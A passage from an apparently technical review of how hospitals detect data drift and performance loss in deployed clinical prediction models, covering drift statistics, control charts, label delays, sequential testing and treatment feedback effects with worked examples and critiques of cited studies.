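$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose four bins each held a quarter of the reference patients, and the live shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Bin | Reference | Live | Contribution |
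|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |

The PSI is about 0.23. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, but the rule comes from credit scoring and does not indicate whether a shift harms patients. The index also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins, and it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other.

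The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids the second problem by comparing each histogram with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *dashi*, describes a software library that uses the distance to compare hospitals or time periods. In the example above, the distance is 0.20.

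The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. It compares the shares of reference and live patients at or below each possible value, and takes the largest gap. In the example, the first two bins hold 50% of reference patients and 70% of live patients, so the gap is 0.20. With 100 patients in each set, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level.

These methods examine one input at a time, so they miss changes in the relationships between inputs. If a fault attached each patient's potassium result to a different patient, the distribution of potassium values would stay the same, and none of the three methods would detect the fault.

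Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity score $k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for two identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With reference records $r$ and live records $v$,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{mean}\,k(r,r')+\text{mean}\,k(v,v')-2\,\text{mean}\,k(r,v)$$

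If the reference and live sets come from the same distribution, a reference record resembles a live one as much as it resembles another reference record, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the records between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of the records for training and the rest for testing. If there are equal numbers of old and new records and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 55% on 1,000 test records would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.002), but the same accuracy on 100 records easily could. The classifier can also rank records by how typical they are of the new data, which helps investigators decide which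 to read first.

### Signals from the data feed

Operational signals measure the data feed itself. Staff can count:

- the share of patients with each input missing;
- the time between taking a sample and the result reaching the model;
- the age of each patient's latest result;
- predictions made per hour, compared with patients in the hospital;
- codes or units that the model does not recognise.

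These counts are easy to compute, and they often help identify a cause that someone can fix. If half of all lactate results disappear at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, an engineer knows roughly where to look, whereas a large MMD doesn't help locate the fault. The faults these counts detect are also associated with worse predictions. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse in months with more missing and late inputs, and the Michigan infection model produced its most extreme errors during outages.

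An alarm limit is simple to set when the usual rate is known. Suppose 30% of patients normally have no lactate result, and the model scores 400 patients a day. By chance alone, the daily share would vary with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so an alarm set three standard errors from the usual rate would sound below 23% or above 37%. The team should compare weekends with other weekends, because staff order fewer tests then.

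Clalit could not have detected the change to its new laboratory kit from operational signals alone, because the kit's results could arrive complete and on time but on a different scale. A hospital therefore also needs to monitor the values themselves.

### False alarms and trivial shifts

Testing many inputs produces false alarms even if nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20, so a team that tests 200 inputs every week should expect about ten false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

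The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 inputs, each test must then reach p < 0.00025, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5%. But real changes become harder to detect. With 100 patients in each set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap would have to reach about 0.30 instead of 0.19, so the shift in the PSI example would no longer be significant. The team would need about 225 patients in each set for a gap of 0.20 to be significant.

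Large samples have the opposite problem. With 10,000 patients in each set and a single test, a gap of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level. Yet that gap could simply mean that the old median is now the 52nd percentile, which would rarely affect care.

Researchers have long treated the training and test images in MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, as if they came from one distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that the two sets differ. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a comparison with the test sixes gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their check for harm showed that this real difference did not damage predictions.

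A p-value makes a poor alarm limit when there are many patients, because it measures the evidence for a change, not its size. A limit on the distance between the current data and the reference data works better. To set it, a team can draw many samples of the usual size from the reference period, measure how far they differ from one another, and raise an alarm only when the current distance is well above that range. The team can also pay closer attention to the inputs that most affect predictions.

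### The standard comparison of methods

Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting shift, and later medical studies built on their comparison. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating or enlarging images, and removing images of one category. They measured how often each method detected a shift at the 5% level with different numbers of new images.

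| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on an image classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall, black-box shift detection, used the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gives to each category. A hospital already has these outputs from its deployed model. The method came from earlier work on label shift, but it also worked for many other shifts. The researchers were surprised that testing each dimension separately, with a Bonferroni correction, did about as well as MMD, which tests all the dimensions together.

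Small shifts were much harder to detect. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and with 10,000 images it still detected only 54% of the small ones. The removal of images of one category, a form of label shift, was detected 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

The researchers also tried to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They obtained correct labels for only the images that looked most typical of the new data, then measured the model's accuracy on them. This needed between a hundredth and a thousandth as many labels as the full dataset. In one test, with photographs of objects taken from different angles, the method correctly identified a clear shift as harmless. In a hospital, a clinician could do the equivalent by reviewing the few most unusual records after an alarm.

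The detection rates don't apply to hospitals, because they are averages over mostly artificial changes that the researchers chose, and because the same patient may appear several times in a window of hospital data. Rabanser and colleagues list data that arrive over time as an open problem. The finding that sample size limits every method applies more generally.

### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

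*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on a shift that radiologists could plainly see. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. A neural network predicted 14 findings on each image. The drift detector combined these predictions with a compressed version of the image and used MMD to compare time periods.

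Performance tracking did not reveal the shift, because the AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly stable through the first COVID-19 wave in 2020. The combined detector found both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Each comparison used 500 images from two 30-day periods with a gap between them, but fewer people came for X-rays early in the pandemic, so the researchers had to lengthen some periods to collect enough images.

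Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that stable performance is not a reliable sign of stable data, but this doesn't mean the model had become unsafe. If the AUROC was truly unchanged, a check prompted by the alarm would have found no loss in ranking. The stronger reason for concern is that the check might have missed a problem, because none of the 14 findings was COVID-19 and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, whose wording could also have changed.

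To test smaller changes, the researchers added extra patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined detector flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but flagged an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain why the detector was more sensitive to some groups. Rarity alone does not seem to account for it. Younger patients made up only 6% of the total, but the detector was also more sensitive to extra inpatients, who made up 57% of patients, than to extra outpatients, who made up 19%. A hospital that relies on one detector may therefore respond faster to changes in some groups than in others.

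Sample size again made a large difference. With 4,000 images, the detector flagged a 40% increase in male patients. With 500, it fell far short of flagging any increase tested, up to 50%. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

Scores for individual findings changed more than the averages, which changed by less than 3% in a test that altered the mix of hospital sites. However, tracking 14 separate scores is noisier, takes more work, and still requires labels.

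Drift detection can also show when a sample of labelled cases no longer matches the current patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, so it checks its model on 90 men and 10 women each month. If the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check will still show 9.2% until someone changes the sample. An input monitor would detect the change at once. Kore and colleagues describe a similar case.

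### Seven hospitals in the Toronto area

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from images to hospital records. It used data from 143,049 general internal medicine patients at seven hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. A neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers used MMD to compare these predictions between groups or periods. They chose this combination of predictions and MMD after testing several combinations on artificial shifts.

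| Change | What the detector found |
|---|---|
| Male or female patients | No shift |
| Younger age groups | A shift that grew as age fell |
| Admission from a nursing home or another hospital | A shift |
| Academic model used at community hospitals | No shift |
| Community model used at academic hospitals | A shift |
| High-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No shift |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart strain) or D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | Shifts |
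| COVID-19 pandemic | No shift over the whole period, but shifts in April 2020 |

The choice of time window can determine whether a test detects drift. In the COVID-19 example, a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time detected drift, but a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years did not, probably because quieter months diluted the first wave.

The troponin finding is unexpected, because a high-sensitivity test changes what a positive result means. But this detector monitored only the model's predictions. If the model gave troponin little weight, its predictions would barely change, and the lack of an alarm would be appropriate. However, the detector would also miss a concept shift in which the risk associated with a result changed but the predictions did not. The test counts produced shifts even though the assays had apparently not changed, which fits the earlier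 evidence that models learn from clinicians' decisions to order tests.

Some of the detected shifts came with worse predictions. After the BNP and D-dimer changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The standard deviation of this drop was 0.03 across five training runs of the network with different random starting values. This doesn't include the uncertainty from having few patients in a group, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

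The researchers then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the model on recent patients whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were a threshold of p < 0.01, 1,000 hospital stays per test and the previous 60 days of data for each update. Longer retraining made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

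The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, but the paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the diagnostic groups it reports in detail. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The study supports the claim that updating after an alarm can help, but it doesn't support a gain that large.

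Training on data from all seven hospitals helped less, raising the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. A model trained only on community data raised it slightly more at community hospitals, by 0.05. Adding more community data steadily worsened results at academic hospitals.

Detecting drift in the simulation needed no labels, but each model update did, so the hospital would still have to wait for outcomes before updating the model. Daily testing over those 18 months means about 550 tests, which would give five or six false alarms at the 1% level if nothing had changed. False alarms would tend to occur several days in a row because neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days.

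This study and the X-ray study share several researchers, and two of the seven hospitals belong to Trillium, so neither study independently confirms the other.

### Whether a larger shift means worse predictions

Shift measures would be more useful if they predicted lost performance. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in MIMIC-IV, a public database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. They used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, and 2.9% of these patients died in hospital.

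The researchers divided the admissions by year, compressed the inputs to three dimensions and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between every pair of years. The years formed two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, which roughly match the periods before and after the hospital adopted ICD-10 diagnosis codes. They then trained a model on each year and tested it on every other year. Models did best when the training and test years fell on the same side of the change. Both findings held even though the researchers had mapped the old and new codes to common chapters.

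A statistical test found a significant match between grouping the years by their data and grouping them by model performance (p between 0.02 and 0.03 for every measure with random forests). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test treats the 12 years as independent, but anything that changes steadily over time will tend to split into early and late years, whether or not one change causes the other. There was also only one major break to explain. The database, like MIMIC-III, hides exact dates, so some admissions may be in the wrong year, which could exaggerate the break. When Fernández-Narro and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original three-year periods, their main conclusions held.

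The study shows that a large change in coding can appear both in the data and in model performance, but it can't show how large a distance should worry a hospital.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) provides a counterexample. The study tested a model that identifies tumours in small sections of microscope images. The model compares each image with two written descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue. It is not a supervised tumour classifier and had not been trained on the test images. Three hospitals that used one type of scanner supplied the reference set, and two others used different scanners.

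| Compared with the reference hospitals | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Mahalanobis distance (which allows for the usual spread of each feature) | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The images differed greatly at both hospitals, but the model failed at only one. The shift, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was twice as large at the hospital where performance improved slightly. Such a distance adds up every visible difference, such as a change in stain colour, whether or not it makes tumours harder to recognise. An alarm limit based only on this distance would have given the same result for both hospitals.

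### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

Some methods try to estimate live performance directly, without waiting for labels. They use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its prediction. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and the same match holds at other confidence levels, the model's average confidence estimates its accuracy.

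Suppose a model gives 800 patients a 5% risk and 200 patients a 70% risk, and both risks are correct. It predicts "no disease" for the first group with 95% confidence and "disease" for the second with 70% confidence. The estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{800\times0.95+200\times0.70}{1000}=90\%$$

The same risks give an estimate of sensitivity. The predicted number of cases is 140 in the second group and 40 in the first, so the model should detect 140 of 180 cases, or 78%.

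The estimate adapts correctly to covariate shift. If the two groups become equal in size and their risks stay the same, the average confidence and the true accuracy both fall to 82.5%.

Concept shift breaks the method. Suppose a new treatment cuts the true risk in the second group from 70% to 30%, and no input records the treatment. The inputs and predictions don't change, so the estimate is still 90%. The model is now right for only 60 of those 200 patients, however, and its true accuracy is

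$$\frac{800\times0.95+200\times0.30}{1000}=82\%$$

Its sensitivity falls from 78% to 60%.

Modern neural networks are usually too confident, even on familiar data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct for this with labelled cases set aside during development. If a model is 98% confident on average on these cases but right only 90% of the time, they lower its confidence until the average is 90%, then apply the same adjustment to live images.

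A single adjustment can work badly when one outcome is rare. Models tend to be overconfident about the common outcome and underconfident about the rare one, so a correction that fixes the average may leave both wrong. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each outcome separately, which also lets them estimate measures such as sensitivity. Sensitivity matters in medicine because a model that never predicts a disease affecting 2% of patients is still 98% accurate.

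The researchers report that, across six tasks, some of them medical, their method cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining structures on images. These figures compare the method with others, so a hospital can't use them to judge how far a given estimate may be from the truth. The researchers concentrated on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. Such changes can alter the images while the disease and its frequency stay the same, which suits the method better than a new treatment or a changed label would.

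Guan and Zhou used confidence in a simpler way. With $p_i$ as the predicted probability of a tumour in image $i$, their index measures how far predictions lie from an even chance:

$$\text{index}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-0.5|$$

Predicted probabilities of 10% and 90% give a confidence index of 0.8, and probabilities of 47% and 53% give 0.06. At the hospital where the model failed, the index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch of 5,000 images. At the other hospital, it rose by 0.09 to 0.12. The paper suggests using input distances as an early warning and then the confidence index to judge whether the change is harmful.

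This is a sensible order of work, but the evidence for the index comes from only two new hospitals. The 20 batches from each hospital were repeated samples of the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across 40 separate tests. Half of all the images showed tumours. In routine use, a change in this proportion could move the index even if the model recognised tumours as well as before.

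The index also depends on the model becoming less confident when it fails, and Amodei and colleagues had warned about models that stay confident. In the new-treatment example, the index would stay at 0.80 while accuracy fell from 90% to 82%.

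## Checking predictions against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can measure the model's performance directly, whereas label-free methods only estimate it. The hospital can then detect changes that don't affect the inputs, such as a new treatment that lowers the true risk. But outcomes are often few and slow to arrive, and the model's own alerts can change them.

### How many cases a check needs

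The infection model at University of Michigan Health met 188 infections in its live year, or about 47 a quarter. Suppose a similar model normally detects 80% of cases. The 95% margin of error around its measured sensitivity is about 11 percentage points for a quarter and 6 for a year:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{47}}\approx 0.11 \qquad\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{188}}\approx 0.06$$

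If measured sensitivity drops to 70% in one quarter, chance could explain the fall, but the same fall measured over a year is outside the margin of error. If the true sensitivity had dropped to 70%, a quarterly check would detect it less than half the time and a yearly check about nine times in ten. By the end of that year, however, the model would have missed about 19 more infections than it would have without the drop.

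Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so a margin of 3 points would require about 680 infections, or more than three and a half years of data. These margins also leave out any uncertainty in the original 80%. If that figure came from a separate test with 188 cases, the margin for the change, measured with one year of data, would be about 8 points.

The total number of patients makes little difference to how precisely sensitivity can be measured, because only patients with the outcome count. Specificity is much easier to measure. The Michigan model scored more than 26,000 stays without an infection, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 0.4 percentage points. A hospital can therefore detect an increase in false alarms long before an increase in missed cases.

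### Control charts

Hospitals can track a model's monthly errors with control charts, which engineers developed to monitor manufacturing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several. The simplest, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. It detects large, sudden changes but can miss small ones because each alarm depends on only one month's value.

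The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Let $x_t$ be the number of cases the model missed in month $t$, $\mu_0$ the usual number and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart starts at $S_0=0$ and updates each month:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+(x_t-\mu_0)-k\big)$$

An alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $S_t$ from becoming negative during a run of good months, so those months cannot hide a later decline.

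Suppose a hospital has 20 cases a month and the model usually misses four. The team wants to detect a rise to six, so it sets $k$ to half the increase, or 1. If the model misses 6, 4, 8, 7 and 7 cases in successive months, the sum is 1, 0, 3, 5 and 7. With $h=5$, the alarm sounds in the fifth month, when the sum first exceeds $h$. A Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm, because its limit is 9.4 missed cases in a month.

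A lower limit detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The table shows average times for this hospital, assuming that cases are independent and that the usual sensitivity is exactly 80%.

| Alarm rule | Time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Time to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, $h=3$ | 3 years | 4 months |
| CUSUM, $h=5$ | 11 years | 6 months |
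| CUSUM, $h=7$ | 35 years | 8 months |
| Shewhart, three standard deviations | 32 years | 21 months |

CUSUM detects this decline in well under half the time, with a similar rate of false alarms. But the hospital would probably run such charts for several models, measures and patient groups. With 50 charts at $h=5$, it could expect four or five false alarms a year.

A third chart, the exponentially weighted moving average, is suited to detecting gradual changes. At each step, it computes $E_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)E_{t-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the newest value, $x_t$.

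### Moving calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of the outcome against the predicted risk. To follow calibration over time, an analyst can draw the curve for a window of the most recent patients with known outcomes, then move the window forward and draw it again. The slope and intercept summarise each curve.

A longer window makes it much easier to distinguish model error from chance. Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk for each of 1,000 patients, or 80 events in total, but only 60 occur. Chance alone would usually give between 63 and 97, so the model is probably overestimating risk. In a window of 250 patients, the same error would mean 15 events instead of 20, which could easily be chance. When Kopanitsa reanalyzed four deployed systems using different windows, shorter windows gave more variable results, especially for the systems with fewer predictions.

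A decline can still show early when a model makes many predictions. In the first three months, the calibration slope across Kopanitsa's systems was already 0.08 lower on average than in validation.

### Waiting for labels and paying for them

Label delay adds to all these detection times. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes were usually available after 1 to 3 days for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for the imaging model, and 2 to 8 weeks for diagnoses in outpatient clinics.

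Checking too early also biases the results, because a hospital may learn of an event at once but can confirm its absence only when the prediction period ends. Suppose 12 of 100 patients will have a complication within 30 days, six of them in the first ten days. On day ten, counting everyone else as free of complications gives a rate of 6%, half the true figure, while leaving out patients with unknown outcomes gives 100%. Evaluating only patients whose full 30 days have passed avoids this bias but delays the results.

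Some labels exist only if an expert reviews the record. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and 2% of patients have sepsis. Measuring sensitivity to within 6 percentage points would require 188 septic patients. To find that many in a random sample, experts would have to review about 9,400 records, which would take nearly 1,600 hours.

Reviewing only the patients the model flagged would take much less work, and it would give the PPV. It can't give the sensitivity, because the missed cases are among the patients nobody reviewed. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, call this problem verification bias. It also arises when a test result determines who gets a biopsy. A compromise is to review every flagged patient and a random one in 20 of the others, then count each missed case found among the others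 as 20. This saves most of the work, but finding a few more or fewer missed cases by chance can change the sensitivity estimate considerably.

### Monitoring as formal hypothesis testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have stated error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposal covers predictive models, not generative ones. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed and, if they have, whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount.

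Let $M_0$ be the model's performance before deployment, $M_1$ its performance now and $\tau$ the largest drop that clinicians will accept. The performance test compares

$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau \qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

and raises an alarm when the data are strong enough to reject $H_0$. A variant tests $M_1$ against a fixed minimum standard instead of the earlier performance. Another marks each prediction as right or wrong, then tests whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correctness has changed. It can detect errors that have moved into one group of patients while the average stays the same.

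The tests assume that patients within each period are independent draws from one distribution. A ward outbreak, or repeated predictions for the same patient, would break that assumption. The hospital also needs labels from both periods. To reduce the number of labels needed, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitute labels, such as billing codes, or asking experts to label the most informative cases. But if experts label only the cases the model is least sure of, the raw error rate will be too high, so the test must allow for how the team chose those cases.

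Setting $\tau$ in advance is an advantage because it makes the hospital decide how much harm matters before it sees the results. But the burden of proof falls on the person who suspects a problem. If the old sensitivity was 80% and $\tau$ is 5 percentage points, a test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only if the measured sensitivity fell below about 65% in a quarter with 47 cases, or below about 70% in a year with 188.

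Dolin and colleagues describe this test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but it can't do that with its current hypotheses. A failure to reject $H_0$ may only mean that there were too few cases. To demonstrate that the drop is under 5 points, the hospital would have to make a drop of at least 5 points the null hypothesis and reject it. With 188 cases, a model whose performance had not changed would fail this reversed test about half the time. The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show how the tests would perform on hospital data. It lists the shortage of labels as an open problem.

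### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for one planned check. A team that tests each month's new data separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1-0.95^{12}$).

Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) did this for a CUSUM by capping the total chance of a false alarm, for example at 10%, and spreading that chance over time. After each patient, their method simulates many series of outcomes, assuming nothing has changed, and sets the alarm threshold so that the share of simulated series that have crossed it stays within the cap. In their tests, false alarms exceeded the cap when there were few labelled cases at the start, because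 the model's starting performance was then uncertain.

Another approach uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a stated probability of all being correct. The team can therefore check the results after every patient and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same data. Podkopaev and Ramdas used this idea in 2022 to monitor deployed models, and a more recent method builds on theirs.

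### Combining a few true labels with many model-made ones

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for expert labels by having a second model label the cases that experts have not labeled. They then use the expert labels to correct the second model's mistakes.

Let $e_L$ be the deployed model's error rate on the expert-labelled cases. Let $\tilde e_L$ be its error rate on those same cases according to the model-made labels, and $\tilde e_U$ the same figure for the cases without expert labels. The estimated error rate is

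$$\hat R=\eta\,\tilde e_U+(e_L-\eta\,\tilde e_L)$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on model-made labels. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the model-made labels imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 cases. On another 100 cases, experts find 18 errors where the model-made labels imply 13. The second model is therefore missing about 5 points of error, and the corrected estimate is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%.

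The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, because that model's mistakes affect $\tilde e_U$ and $\tilde e_L$ equally. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If the two kinds of label agree on whether the deployed model erred in 93 of the 100 cases, the 95% margin shrinks from 7.5 points with expert labels alone to 5.3, which would otherwise require about twice as many expert labels. A poor second model adds noise, so the method sets $\eta$ according to how closely the two kinds of label have agreed recently. At $\eta=0$, it uses expert labels alone.

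To decide on an alarm, the method averages these estimates from the start of monitoring to time $t$ and calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the true average. It compares this with $U_0$, an upper bound on the error rate under normal conditions, and a tolerated increase $\epsilon$. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon$$

If the true average never exceeds the normal rate by more than $\epsilon$, the chance of any false alarm is at most $\delta$, however long monitoring lasts. The team chooses $\delta$, which was 25% in the main experiments.

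Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee "assumption-free" because it holds for any pattern of shift and any second model. It still has conditions:

- the error measure must have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1;
- cases must be independent;
- every batch must contain at least one true label;
- the labelled and unlabelled cases in a batch must come from the same distribution.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in a hospital. If experts label only flagged patients, or if sicker patients get a confirmed diagnosis sooner, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

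In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. On small photographs with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at about step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800. A method that used no new labels never raised an alarm. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only method at about step 530. More accurate labelling models gave earlier alarms. In a separate check of the language-model task, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

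The delays were 20% and 12% shorter than with true labels alone, a useful but modest gain. Zhang and colleagues also report a benefit for a medical language model when the questions it received gradually shifted to another field. However, none of the tests used patient records.

Averaging from the start of monitoring is a further weakness because it delays detection when a model has worked well for years. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then rises to 20%, and the tolerated increase is 2 percentage points. Even if every error were known, the average would take another 250 days to pass 12%.

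### When a useful alert makes the model look wrong

All these methods rely on the recorded outcome to show whether the prediction was right. This assumption fails when clinicians act on the prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, and its alert leads doctors to give a treatment that halves the risk. Fifteen patients have the event instead of 30. The model then appears to overestimate risk twofold, and the treatment's effect may trigger an alarm on a control chart.

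Treatment can hide real drift. Suppose a model predicts a 30% untreated risk for a group of 100 patients, but their untreated risk has doubled to 60%. If treatment halves that risk, 30 patients would have the event, and the model would look perfectly calibrated while understating the untreated risk by half.

Retraining on these outcomes can turn the apparent error into a real one. The new model predicts a 15% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 20%, they no longer trigger an alert, doctors stop treating them and the number of events returns to 30. Dolin and colleagues list a similar case, in which extra care prevents readmissions and the model treats the drop in readmissions as lower risk.

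A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues (2023) note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a model has labelled high-risk. It would be more serious if a model wrongly predicted that some patients could not survive and doctors withdrew treatment as a result. Those patients' deaths would make the predictions look correct, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

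Negative predictions can look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model predicts that 900 patients will avoid readmission even without a follow-up appointment. If none of them had an appointment, 45 would be readmitted, so 95% of the predictions are correct. But doctors notice that 100 of the 900 look frail and arrange appointments for them. If those 100 include 20 of the 45, only 25 of the other 800 are readmitted, and the observed accuracy among those 800 is almost 97%.

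### Measuring performance despite treatment

One remedy is to check the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it could not have altered their outcomes. These are mostly low-risk patients, so the model's AUROC or overall error rate among them is a poor guide to its performance on everyone else. Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that a team can still monitor calibration by comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk, if either of two conditions holds.

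The simpler condition is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Doctors often break it by treating patients who look worse than their records suggest. The weaker condition allows this as long as the effect on the untreated group's risk stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% might have a true risk of 20% because doctors treated the sicker ones. If that 10-point difference never changes, a rise from 20% to 30% among untreated patients still means a 10-point rise in the whole group.

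The difference would change if doctors began to distrust the model and relied more on their own judgement. When Feng and colleagues simulated this change happening at the same time as a real shift, the chance of detecting the shift fell by 30%. They think the two are unlikely to coincide.

Doctors who trust a model too much can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. The researchers compared doctors who ignored the predictions with doctors who treated nearly everyone above a 50% risk. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, trust delayed detection substantially, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the changes also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

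Weighting can make untreated patients represent the whole group. If doctors treat 90% of high-risk patients, each untreated one counts as ten, so a single chance event also counts as ten and the estimate becomes unstable. The team must also spend time learning how doctors choose whom to treat before it can begin monitoring, and it can't verify that the records contain everything that influenced those choices. The method fails completely if doctors treat every patient of some kind. Feng and colleagues (2023), citing Lenert and colleagues (2019), say this becomes more likely as a model becomes more accurate.

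Randomly assigning patients to treatment or usual care removes the need to guess why doctors treated them. In the earlier example, however, every 100 flagged patients left untreated would have 15 additional events, so such a trial is hard to justify unless doctors are unsure whether the treatment helps. A model can also predict separate risks with and without treatment, so that a treatment's benefit isn't mistaken for a low underlying risk. Its training data must still include some untreated high-risk patients.

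The 2023 study compared six monitoring procedures in a simulation of a model for unplanned readmission. Each procedure tracked average predictive values, predictive values in chosen subgroups, or whether predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup, under either randomised or ordinary treatment. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment gave erratic results. It raised an alarm fastest when risk changed for everyone, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

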